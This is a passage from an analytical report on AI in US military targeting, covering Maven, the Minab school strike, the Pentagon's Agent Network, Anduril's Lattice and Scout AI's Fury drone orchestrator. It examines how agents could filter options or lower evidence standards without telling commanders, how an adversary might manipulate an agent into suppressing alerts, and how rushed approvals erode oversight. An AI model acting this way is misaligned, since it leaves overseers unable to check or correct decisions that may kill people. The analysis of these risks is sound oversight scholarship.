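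However, the 20 people were working in exercises, where the most realistic stage is firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco doesn't say how the corps measured performance. The figure of 20 may also leave out people who do part of the work elsewhere, such as those who train the detection models. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the system's development at the corps and has since retired, has made a more modest claim. He said that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, and that it has improved since, according to Hvylya, which relays The Economist. The two ratios don't contradict each other, because planning a war and running a targeting cell are different jobs. But the evidence for the hundredfold saving is weaker than its popularity suggests.

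A second claim is that Maven produces 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware attributes it to Whitworth, at Palantir's conference in March 2026, but doesn't quote him. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* changes this to up to 1,000 targets nominated for strikes every hour. The figure began as a goal for how many decisions people would make, including decisions not to strike. In the agency's transcript, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that Army leaders were trying to use Maven to meet "a new vision" in which units would make a thousand good decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Probasco had written almost the same sentence nine months earlier, also describing it as something Army leaders hoped for.

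Putting the two numbers together gives a sense of what that goal would demand. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time between them in an hour:

$$\frac{20 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{1{,}000 \text{ decisions}} = 72 \text{ person-seconds per decision}$$

If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different settings. The 20 people took part in exercises, while the thousand decisions are a goal that no source shows a cell of 20 reaching.

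A sensible team would also spend less than the 72-second average on easy cases and more on hard ones. Suppose 800 of the thousand are obvious rejections, such as duplicates, and take ten seconds each. The remaining 200 would then get more than five minutes each. This works only if the team can tell in ten seconds which cases are easy, and they would probably rely on the software's labels to do so.

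CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing. Supporting the claim would require error rates, such as how often a cell of 20 approves a wrong target compared with the older, larger cell.

### "100 percent machine-generated"

In June 2025, Whitworth also described products that NGA was already circulating as "100 percent machine-generated," which sounds as if humans no longer review them. Tom's Hardware used the same phrase in March 2026, but for intelligence that it said Maven would start sending commanders by that June.

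In that talk, covered in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth was describing a warning label, not the approval of targets. NGA puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on products made by AI so that commanders and the president know what they are looking at and can ask questions. The label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only sent out the result. On targeting, Whitworth added that the model may have to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check".

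The products can still affect targeting. An officer deciding about the launcher might draw on a report about the warehouse that no analyst has read. She can at least learn this from the label, provided that the person or language model copying the report's conclusion into a summary also copies the label.

### From approval to release

In Stanley's demonstration, a person approved a target and ordered the strike on a screen. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that the company can automate much of what follows the approval (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). Once a human operator approves a target, the software can connect the sensor that found it to the effector that will hit it. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

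One representative gave the example of a message sent directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a radio network that allied forces use to exchange data. The pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The representative called this an automated strike "that works". Rozouvan understood from the conversations that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to effectors automatically. All of this comes from the vendor, and the trials don't show that any force has used such an arrangement in combat.

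If the example is accurate, the person who approves the target and the pilot are both still in the loop, and the aircraft can't release a missile unless the pilot acts. But the pilot may receive little more than a location, and may therefore be unable to tell a launcher from a school bus. Pilots have long released weapons at coordinates that others chose, but fewer people are now involved between the first approval and the release. The staff who carried detections by hand from one system to the next were slow and sometimes made mistakes, but each of them could also question a detection.

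Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the UK, told Janes that a human remains in the loop. She added that the system is "adaptable" to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. The amount of human review therefore depends on the customer's settings, which an outsider can't infer from the product.

### Who checks the target

Palantir says that people select and approve targets and that Maven supports their decisions. Louis Mosley, who heads its UK business, says the militaries that use the software are responsible for targeting, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran as head of US Central Command, similarly said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express.

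Critics mostly accept that a person gives the approval, but they argue that in a fast war the person has too little time for it to mean much, and that the Pentagon has cut the staff who might have caught mistakes. The Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by Tom's Hardware, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing and closed its centre for civilian protection. These criticisms are compatible with Palantir's claim that people make the decisions, and the public record supports that claim much better than it supports the idea that the approvals are careful.

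In the worst known case from the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike killed 123 children, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, and more than 150 people, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so the account below relies on officials who described its findings anonymously to Bloomberg, as relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and other outlets.

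The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular. The staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the school. The building had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it that way. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack the school, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The officials discussed Maven as a whole and didn't single out a language model.

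The officials also blamed the short time allowed for finalising targets, and cuts to the teams that assess civilian harm. No member of those teams reviewed the site before the attack, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The software was therefore not the only failure, and may not have been the main one. The reliance on it looks like automation bias, which a later section examines, but staff also thought that Maven checked for stale intelligence. Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error.

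After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, including inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. This seems sensible, though it gives staff more reason to expect the software to catch errors, as they wrongly did before Minab. The tools would have caught the error there only if they could read the system that held the analyst's note, or compare the old record with newer satellite images, which had shown the school's football pitch since 2018.

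## The Pentagon's Agent Network

Most of Maven's language-model tools respond only when an officer asks them something. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme to build agents that monitor military data continuously and raise matters with a commander without being asked. The commander still decides what to do, but the agents determine when a decision is needed and which options to present. People disagree sharply about how much the commander's judgment is worth under this arrangement. They mostly argue from how agents work and how armies delegate, because very little about Agent Network is public.

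### What the Pentagon has announced

The Pentagon's digital and AI office, which also runs the Maven Smart System, leads the programme with US Pacific Command, European Command and Southern Command. The launch announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names two contractors but no language model. Palantir supplies the command software the programme builds on, and Lumbra, a newer company, makes software that coordinates agents.

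The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". A tool inside Maven has already worked at close to that speed. During the war with Iran, it summarised the previous 24 hours for the head of US Transportation Command in about 15 seconds, according to an official quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026).

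The Pentagon also says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Agents could still nominate and rank targets. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the first uses will include "predictive targeting" but doesn't explain the term. If an agent narrowed three hundred trucks to three and a commander picked one, she would have selected the target, and the Pentagon's statement would still be true.

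"Within seconds" describes the software's speed. The Pentagon hasn't said how long the commander then has to respond to an option, or what happens if nobody does. If the limit holds, no strike should go ahead without a response, but the limit doesn't cover lesser actions, such as moving a drone to get a better look.

The Pentagon speaks of a launch but promises testing "throughout development and fielding", so the date seems to mark the start of a programme more than the arrival of a finished system. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any results since. In September, Harper reports, digital and AI office head Cameron Stanley credited Maven when he praised AI's part in the Iran war. In October, Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) still described Agent Network as an effort to develop and test agents.

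Outsiders have raised doubts. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation per token and will make things up when a task needs more computation than its tokens allow. This objection is weaker against agents than against models used on their own, since an agent can use more tokens on a hard problem or pass a calculation to ordinary software.

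A Pentagon intelligence-security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices are starting to use agents, some built by their own staff, and that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge. Agent Network might help because, according to MeriTalk, units would share agents over a common network instead of building their own. Shared agents are easier to monitor, though a fault in one would reach every command that uses it.

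### Choosing from what the agents show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 reports arrive overnight and 50 of them call for action. The agent raises 60 reports, of which 40 call for action and 20 are false alarms. A commander with perfect judgment throws out the 20 and acts correctly on the 40. She has still missed 10 of the 50, and no decision about the 60 in front of her could have changed that. For any report that calls for action:

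$$P(\text{right action}) = P(\text{agent raises it}) \times P(\text{right action once raised})$$

If review begins with the agent's list, it can do no better than the first factor, which is 80% here. The commander's override rate that night, 20 out of 60, would look like healthy scepticism.

Finding the missed reports afterwards is also hard. They are 10 of the 9,940 that the agent held back, or about 0.1%. If her staff reread 200 of the held-back reports at random, they would have about an 82% chance of finding none of the ten.

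An agent can similarly leave out options. Suppose it offers a commander the choice to strike a convoy now, strike it tonight or follow it with a drone, but doesn't suggest calling the allied force that may own the convoy. She can refuse all three options and may think of the call herself, but she would have to do so under time pressure, with three finished plans on her screen.

Human staffs also narrow a commander's choices, but their sections often disagree in front of her. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a white paper by a company that builds military agents, describes how the intelligence, operations and planning sections each bring their own view for the commander to weigh. The company expects agents to take over many of these sections' functions and to weigh the trade-offs too. The agents could then settle disagreements before the commander hears them.

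Some advocates want commanders to receive less information. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College's press, describes a hypothetical officer who receives an AI's suggestion that heat signatures in a ravine may indicate an artillery staging point. He requests a strike "without needing full feeds or layered reports", while analysts at headquarters continue to study the overall situation. He could have rejected the suggestion, but he had little information with which to judge it.

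One partial remedy is a record of the options the software rejected. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* urges the Pentagon to buy only software that logs why it chose one course of action over another. An investigator could use such a log to find options the agent considered and rejected, but not options it never generated.

### Why the useful features may be the problem

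Davidovic argues that no engineer can simply fix this, because the features that make agents useful are the ones that push human judgment aside. She wrote in April 2026, before the launch, about language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle in which people may die. Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, seems to fit. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Four features make agents better than older software at this work: initiative, interpretation, goal-directed behaviour and memory.
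2. Each feature moves to the model some decision that a person, or a rule fixed in advance, used to make.
3. These decisions largely determine why one target gets hit and another doesn't, because they produce the evidence about both.
4. Human judgment does its job only if it is a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
5. So in the steps that such agents perform, human judgment is ineffectual.

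She concludes that these uses can't meet the standard in the draft text of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

She supports the second premise feature by feature. An agent with initiative gathers more evidence without asking. If tree shade once made an enemy vehicle look a different colour, the agent may accept a lower confidence level next time or send another sensor, and it can do so without telling any officer that the standard of proof has changed. Interpretation lets the agent go beyond reconciling sensors that disagree and treat the disagreement itself as significant.

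A goal-directed agent breaks an order to keep air superiority over a sector into smaller goals, which it reorders when a new radar track appears. The sensors therefore receive instructions based on the model's interpretation of the commander's intent. The agent also has memory, so a record of an earlier ambush may lead it to respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer. The officer can't easily tell whether the agent had better information than she did or made a mistake.

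The fourth premise is easier to doubt, because Davidovic states it more strongly in some places than in others. In one place human judgment must be "a key part of an explanation", in another it must at least form part of one, and in a third she objects that nobody's intent could "sufficiently explain" the outcome. A commander who orders attacks on a brigade's supplies easily meets the weakest version, since her order is part of the reason a fuel depot blew up. But she would fail the strongest even with an entirely human staff, because her order alone never explains why they picked that depot.

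The argument relies on the middle version, so its result depends on how much the agent decides in a particular system. That is a good reason to inspect each system closely, but weaker support for her conclusion that militaries can't justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal settings for the foreseeable future.

### Three objections and her replies

Davidovic first considers the objection that people already exercise judgment when they design and test an agent, and that international proposals increasingly count judgment before deployment. She replies that judgment can be too far from the outcome to serve its purpose, and that this happens when an agent sets its own smaller goals and changes its plan from memory. Her reply is persuasive for an agent that has accumulated months of memories since its last test, but less so for one that starts each mission with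 the memory its testers saw and can pursue only goals they approved. Engineers could build this more limited agent, though it would lose some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agents while they work. Davidovic finds it hard to imagine real-time supervision without a second layer of agents to interpret the first, and people would then be supervising that second layer. She leaves open whether that would be enough. Nobody could watch every step at this volume, but approval steps fixed in ordinary code don't require a second layer of agents. She makes a better reply in a footnote, where she argues that people who monitor agents judge whether software is performing as expected, not whether a particular building is a lawful target.

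The last objection, which the Pentagon also makes, is that a person makes the final decision. In the Department of War announcement, Stanley promises to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Davidovic responds with her comparison to a prosecutor who never hears about the suspect's alibi. Agent Network would add a problem that the comparison doesn't cover, because software that decides when to raise a matter also determines which cases no person reviews.

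How serious this is depends on why one wants human judgment. Davidovic lists four reasons people give: safety, responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. The safety concern depends on whether agents leave out important evidence more often than human staffs do, and she gives no error rates for either. If agents left out less, a commander could make better decisions while understanding them less. A low error rate would do less to address concerns about responsibility, because when a strike goes wrong, someone has to answer for evidence that no person put together.

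She wants governments to stop treating human judgment as a central safeguard in steps where it can't work, and to focus instead on testing, guardrails and limits on how far a person may be from the outcome. She accepts that human judgment can reduce the risk in other steps, such as when an object-recognition system picks targets for one-way weapons. She doesn't recommend more human sign-offs, and she considers a ban unrealistic.

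### Agents that alert and agents that plan

Scale AI, which sells such agents, sees the same features as reasons to give them more to do. It is also connected to the Pentagon's efforts through a CSIS report, Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. The digital and AI office that leads Agent Network funded the report, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI. Scale AI's white paper describes two systems, both still in development.

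The alerting system uses data from existing sensors. In the company's example, a carrier group passes through a crowded strait at night, among tankers, fishing boats running dark and drones just above the waves. Small detection agents monitor the data for departures from a normal baseline. When one finds an anomaly, it sends the coordinates to a coordinating agent, which points a better camera or a drone at the spot. Agents can also predict where a moving object will go and turn cameras towards its path. Officers then receive alerts in order of priority.

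When bandwidth is short, the agents give more frame rate and resolution to the highest-priority target and drop or summarise data from less critical areas. This weakens the safeguard of opening the raw feed, because the full feed may be unavailable for areas the agents ranked low.

The planning system is further from finished. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced a prototype called Thunderforge in March 2025. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which are also partners in Agent Network, are testing it. A plan for a whole theatre of war can take two years to write, and staffs often skip detailed simulation in a crisis because it takes too long.

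With Thunderforge, a planner would type a question in ordinary language. Agents would run it through military simulators, read the results and start further runs with changed variables. This could produce hundreds of thousands of scenarios, and planners would choose from a structured set of them. Scale AI expects this to cut the time needed to check a course of action from weeks or months to hours or days. It concedes that updating plans automatically from live sensor data is "not yet a capability".

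Most of the options that planners don't see would be runs that scored badly, and the scores depend on what the simulator includes. A plan that works only if a neighbouring country opens its ports could rank first in a simulator where those ports are always open. The specialists who now operate these models might notice the assumption, but planners could run simulations without them. The company considers this an advantage because it would free the specialists for harder problems.

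### The case for "on the loop"

The company argues for moving people from in the loop to on the loop because human review is too slow. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a white paper by two of its executives, calls manual review of every data packet a "fatal bottleneck". It points to air defences such as Patriot, which already engage incoming missiles faster than a chain of command could respond, and quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll's remark that a human brain can't keep up with a swarm of 1,000 drones. The paper concludes that commanders should set goals and limits, and intervene only in the most important decisions.

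This argument treats two different arrangements as one. In one passage, a commander on the loop receives higher-level courses of action "presented for decision". That commander still seems to be in the loop, but approves whole plans. In another passage, people supervise without "approving every action in real time", which is the usual meaning of on the loop. The air-defence examples support the second arrangement for incoming missiles, but offer little support for using it to write a campaign plan or decide whether a warehouse is a target, where a delay of several minutes is often acceptable.

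Scale AI partly concedes this, as it expects individual targeting, urban operations and strategic effects that could escalate a conflict to require a direct human decision, "even at some cost in tempo". Since Agent Network is partly for targeting, the Pentagon's stated limit looks right even by Scale AI's standards.

The white paper also warns that an enemy who manipulated an agent could make it suppress alerts, or produce wrong but plausible courses of action that people approve in a hurry. It adds that a model's written reasoning is no substitute for a real explanation, because a convincing rationale can hide an error. Yet it earlier lists such reasoning among the things that would make the alerting system "a trusted partner".

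The company recommends a useful experiment: pitting planning staffs with agents against staffs without them. To measure omissions, the organisers would also have to plant a known number of threats in the data and count how many each staff missed.

### Agents as subordinates

Human staff already filter what commanders see, and few people would say this makes a commander's judgment empty. Armed forces have also long relied on mission command, in which commanders explain their goals and leave much of the method to subordinates. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published by War on the Rocks, Nichols (2026) proposes treating agents the same way. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer writing in a personal capacity, wants units to qualify agents for particular missions, give them intent and limits, and trust them according to how they perform when cut off from headquarters. The commander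 would be responsible for all of the risk.

The comparison is a good answer to the strongest version of Davidovic's standard, because human staffs would fail it too. But human subordinates differ from agents in important ways, several of which Nichols acknowledges. Officers trust a subordinate with a hard task partly because he has handled easier ones. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols would therefore certify agents task by task. Certification is feasible for writing an exploit but much harder for noticing what a commander needs to know, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.

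An officer who withholds a report can lose his career. Because an agent can't be punished that way, Nichols holds the commander who fielded it fully responsible, and sees this as a way to stop people from blaming their software. This responsibility gives the commander a strong motive to check her agents but no more information, so she could end up answering for an omission that she had no practical way to detect.

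Agents can also fail together. Suppose two analysts each miss 5% of the important reports. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss the same report only 0.25% of the time, whereas two copies of a model with the same blind spot might both miss nearly 5%. The copies wouldn't match perfectly, since models often give different answers to the same question, but that variation can't replace a colleague with different training. On the other hand, Nichols points out that engineers who find a flaw in a model they control can correct it in every copy.

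His practical evidence comes from a hobby. Since 2023 he has run agents in his basement that search for underpriced computer hardware, and he doesn't claim that this experience applies to combat. He therefore proposes a trial in which about six officers would each command a unit of agents on real missions for a year. Each unit would have ten humans, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer, and would keep records of its mission orders, the tasks given to its agents and every human intervention. The tr
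ials would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical weapons.

Davidovic's argument implies that this line is in the wrong place, since intelligence analysis is one of the steps where she thinks human judgment is lost. If one unit's agents choose which convoy to report and another unit's pilots bomb it, the agents haven't used force, but they have strongly influenced which convoy was hit. The records Nichols wants would help an investigator trace that strike to the agents' report, but they would help much less if the agents failed to report a convoy they should have.

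## Anduril's Lattice in air and drone defence

Defence against small drones leaves far less time for human review than the planning and intelligence work the Pentagon wants Agent Network to do. The US military has chosen Lattice, a command-and-control platform from the American weapons company Anduril, for much of this defence. Lattice automates most of the work between spotting a drone and stopping it, and the person in charge may have only seconds to object. No public information suggests that a language model makes Lattice's decisions, so the crisis simulations are a poor guide to what could go wrong.

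### Three jobs for one platform

Lattice combines data from radars, cameras and infrared detectors, which report in different formats, into one picture. It then classifies the objects it is tracking and ranks them by importance. Next it recommends a response, which may be only to send a drone for a closer look when the data is poor. Finally, it can send tasks to connected equipment, including weapons. Davidovic bases this description largely on Anduril's product page, so it covers what the company says Lattice can do. A given customer may use only some of these functions.

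The US Army wants Lattice for fire control against drones, which means calculating how to hit a target and directing a weapon at it. Anduril won the competition for this work in October 2025 (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). Lattice is now the basis of the Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver programme. In March 2026, the task force that coordinates drone defence across the US government also chose Lattice as its common command software, with a first order of $87 million (PJ Media, 2026, *America Steps Up Drone Defense With New Tracking System*).

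The defences of Guam, a US island in the western Pacific, belong to several services and must also deal with missiles. Anduril showed a prototype battle manager for them at the exercise Valiant Shield 2026, less than six months after it won the contract. Defence Connect's *Anduril demonstrates AI-powered Battle Manager during Valiant Shield 2026* reports that the software displays each weapon's status and how many interceptors remain, and recommends engagements. Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated its own prototype for Guam in a simulation in August. That prototype also recommends when to fire and which weapon to use.

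The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a much broader project to put the data and software of whole divisions on one network. Lattice is its backbone and carries data, applications and AI models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Anduril won a five-year Army contract in October 2026, worth as much as $1.8 billion, to extend the network to more units, beginning with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

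| Role | Status | What the software does | What a person does | Public sign of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone defence | Some kits delivered; Army fire control selected and tested | Tracks drones, automates fire control | Manages several threats at once; approval of each shot unclear | None |
| Guam battle manager | Prototype demonstrated | Recommends engagements | Decides on the recommendations | None |
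| NGC2 | In use at exercises, now expanding | Carries data and AI models, some of which nominate targets | Decides whether to order fire | Possible in other applications on the network |

### From detection to interception

Anduril has delivered drone-defence kits to US Northern Command, which protects American territory. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Demonstrates and Delivers Counter-UAS Capabilities to USNORTHCOM* lists the kits' components, which is enough to outline how they would engage a drone.

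Suppose a small drone flies towards a base at night. A unit called Mobile Sentry detects and tracks it. Wisp, an infrared sensor, picks up its heat, and Pulsar searches for a radio link between the drone and its pilot. Lattice combines these readings into one track and labels it a small drone. To stop the drone, Pulsar can jam radio signals, or an interceptor called Anvil can hit it. If Pulsar finds no radio link, jamming may do nothing, so Anvil is the better choice. In the version with the most human review, Lattice recommends Anvil, the operator accepts, and Lattice sends the interceptor.

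Anduril says that Lattice allows detection, tracking, classification and engagement "in seconds", according to COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*. Neither the company nor the Army seems to have published times for the separate steps, but a rough calculation shows what might be left for the operator. Suppose the base detects a drone at distance $R$, has to stop it no closer than $r$, and the drone flies at speed $v$. Then

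$$t_{\text{decision}} = \frac{R - r}{v} - t_{\text{classify}} - t_{\text{intercept}}$$

where the last two terms are the time Lattice takes to classify the drone and the time Anvil takes to reach it.

In a hypothetical case, a drone flying at 50 metres a second appears 4 kilometres away and takes 70 seconds to come within 500 metres. If classification takes 15 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 10, the operator has 45 seconds, which is enough to look at a camera image. If trees hide the drone until it is 2 kilometres away, she has only five seconds, because classification and the interceptor's flight still take 25. If 15 drones appear together at 4 kilometres and she handles them one by one, she has three seconds for each.

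Faster software can also leave more time for human review. If Lattice classified the drone behind the trees in five seconds instead of 15, the operator would have 15 seconds to decide instead of five. Commanders can let her use the extra time for that decision or assign her more drones.

### What the operator decides

In *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025), an announcement carried by ASDNews, Anduril promises that Lattice "automates fire control" and lets one operator manage several threats at once. This could mean that the software aims and the operator approves each shot, or that the software fires while the operator watches. *Anduril Awarded 10-Year $642M Program of Record to Deliver CUAS Systems*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, describes a Marine Corps programme in which Lattice "autonomously" detects, tracks, identifies and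 neutralises threats while operators make "critical decisions". If neutralising is autonomous, it is hard to tell which critical decisions remain.

The human role is clearer elsewhere. Janes reports that in a British base-defence project in 2021, Lattice alerted operators to intruders and offered them options. Defence Connect describes the Guam battle manager as decision support that generates "autonomous recommendations". *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that in the NGC2 exercises, AI models nominate ground targets and the commander decides whether to order artillery fire. These descriptions put a human in the loop, at least in exercises and demonstrations.

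A commander can also make part of the decision in advance. US air defenders have long used three standing orders. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Software could apply these orders much faster than human crews can. It could also apply narrower ones, such as permission to jam any unidentified drone within a kilometre but not to launch an interceptor. Public accounts of Lattice don't list which rules it can apply without human approval.

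They also don't specify what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Letting an unanswered request expire is cautious for a strike on a parked vehicle, but it lets an incoming drone through. This gives a base commander a good reason to put the operator on the loop. However, an operator with five seconds to stop the interceptor would have little chance to discover that the target was a returning friendly drone.

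### Signs of a language model

Davidovic accepts that Lattice uses deep learning, but she found no public evidence of a language-model agent "at its heart". As far as she knows, Lattice combines sensor data through structured pipelines, in which programmers fix the order of the processing steps. Neither Anduril's announcement of the Army programme nor Defence Connect's account of the Guam demonstration mentions a language model that answers operators' questions, writes plans or issues tasks. Companies like to advertise such features, so the omission is weak evidence that Lattice lacks them.

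Anduril's partnership with OpenAI is the best reason to suspect that Lattice uses a language model to pick interceptors, but it doesn't show that Lattice does. Anduril announced the partnership in December 2024, partly to "Protect U.S. and Allied Forces". In October 2025 it introduced EagleEye, which it advertised as a way to put AI into a soldier's helmet, but that "AI" could simply be object-recognition software.

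NGC2 is more likely to include a language model. The Army is designing the network to take on new AI models quickly, and Joseph Welch, who is responsible for the Army's command-and-control purchases, told Heininger that soldiers would get "generalized AI capabilities" as well as target recognition. Those could well include language models that sort and summarise reports. The network also runs other companies' software. In its first live-fire exercise, targeting ran on Lattice together with Palantir's Target Workbench, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*. So even if Lattice itself has no language model, another part of the same targeting process could still use one.

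How long a person has to review a proposal is a separate question from what kind of software produced it. A planning staff might have a day to study a plan written by a language model, while an air-defence operator might have five seconds to check a label from a radar classifier. Rushed approval is a greater concern for the operator, but studies of language models apply mainly to the planning staff. Those studies used crisis games and found that a model's choices can change with the wording of its instructions, the country it advises, or from one run to the next. A radar classifier isn't given a crisis scenario and doesn't choose between threats and concessions. It is more likely to fail by mistaking a large bird for a drone. To measure how often that happens, testers need to fly friendly drones and aircraft past the sensors among real birds, rather than run more crisis games.

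A language model could still influence an engagement without controlling the interceptor. Davidovic imagines a version of Lattice in which a model reads a written report of enemy vehicles near a tree line at dusk, connects it to heat readings from the night before, and flags a threat. In air defence, a model might conclude from intelligence reports that an attack will come from the north. If Lattice then needed less evidence to label a drone from the north as hostile, the studies of wording and inconsistency would matter a lot. The operator would see only the label, and she couldn't read the reports behind it in five seconds.

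### Mass attacks and friendly aircraft

The case for very brief review is that mass attacks leave little time for anything longer. In the first days of the war with Iran, Tehran launched more than 2,000 drones at targets in the Middle East, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by the conservative opinion site PJ Media. One attack, in Kuwait on 1 March, killed six American troops. PJ Media doesn't claim that slow approval caused those deaths, and late detection or a shortage of interceptors could have had the same result. Tyler Griffin, who runs Lockheed Martin's counter-drone business, says in the company's *C-UAS Challenge* that defenders facing a swarm "might only have seconds between each critical decision". Griffin has products to sell, but the arithmetic above also suggests that defenders have very little time.

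Mistakes in drone defence also have different consequences from mistaken strikes on buildings. A drone has no crew, so shooting one down by mistake usually destroys only equipment, while letting an armed one through can kill people. During a mass attack, this is a strong argument for letting software act against anything that is clearly a drone.

This is a much weaker argument for using the same setting every night. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Northern Command counted over 350 unauthorised drone flights at 100 installations in 2024. An unauthorised flight isn't necessarily an attack, and radar can't establish what the pilot intended. An operator who sees one drone and no sign of others may have time to try to find out.

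An opinion piece from Free Press objects to the whole approach, on the grounds that Anduril presents Lattice as faster than "human decision loops". In the company's announcement of the Army programme, the phrase describes the attackers, which can strike "before human decision loops close". But Anduril also complains there that current systems can't carry out kill-chain decisions fast enough, so the critics are partly right about the direction of the design.

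Their concern is most serious when the target might be a crewed aircraft. Air-defence crews have accidentally shot down friendly aircraft before, as a later section describes. Lattice could make this less likely, because operators can tell friendly aircraft from threats more easily when both appear on the same map. But if a friendly helicopter's identification signal failed and the software labelled it hostile, every operator on the network might see the same wrong label, and checking another screen would not reveal the error.

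The published tests don't show which effect is larger. Anduril says Lattice destroyed four out of four targets in a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, but DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* cites only the company for that result. A system that hits half its targets on average would still hit four out of four in one trial out of 16. More importantly, a record of hits doesn't show how often the software would have fired at something friendly. During the same trial, Anduril connected an unfamiliar sensor and weapon within hours. That speed is useful in a war where drones change every few months, but it leaves operators little time to learn about the errors the new sensor makes.

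Better evidence may come from Project Flytrap 5.0, a 2026 exercise that Defence Leaders calls the most significant field validation of Lattice so far. According to the U.S. Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*, the exercise combined live tests with instrumented data collection, so the Army may be able to calculate how often operators and software misidentified objects. Until such figures are public, a sensible compromise would be to let the software fire unprompted only at objects too small to carry a person, and only during a mass attack. The software would probably still shoot down some friendly drones, and the rule would protect aircrews only if the software judged size correctly.

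## Drone fleets commanded in plain language

An air-defence crew using Lattice has to respond when the drones arrive, but a commander who sends drones to attack can usually choose the moment, so there is time to read a plan before anything moves. In the newest systems, a language model writes that plan from an order in everyday words and then directs the vehicles that carry it out. Engineers call this software an orchestrator because it turns one commander's intent into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. Without it, each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*.

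The public evidence comes mostly from one company's demonstration and an unfinished Pentagon contest. In the demonstration, a person seems to have approved the plan but not the strike itself.

### From an order to an explosion

In February 2026, the Californian start-up Scout AI (2026) released a video of its orchestrator, Fury, directing a ground vehicle and several drones against a truck. The company says it filmed the mission on real hardware, with no script and nobody steering. TechSpot's report adds details, some from Wired's interview with the company's chief executive.

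The mission began with an order to Fury. TechSpot describes a phrase entered into the system, while New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes spoken orders, so it isn't clear whether the commander typed the order or spoke it. Either way, a commander can give Fury a goal, such as "find the red vehicle", instead of telling a robot to move forward ten metres.

A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) then wrote a plan. According to Scout AI, Fury submits this plan to the commander and waits for approval before executing anything.

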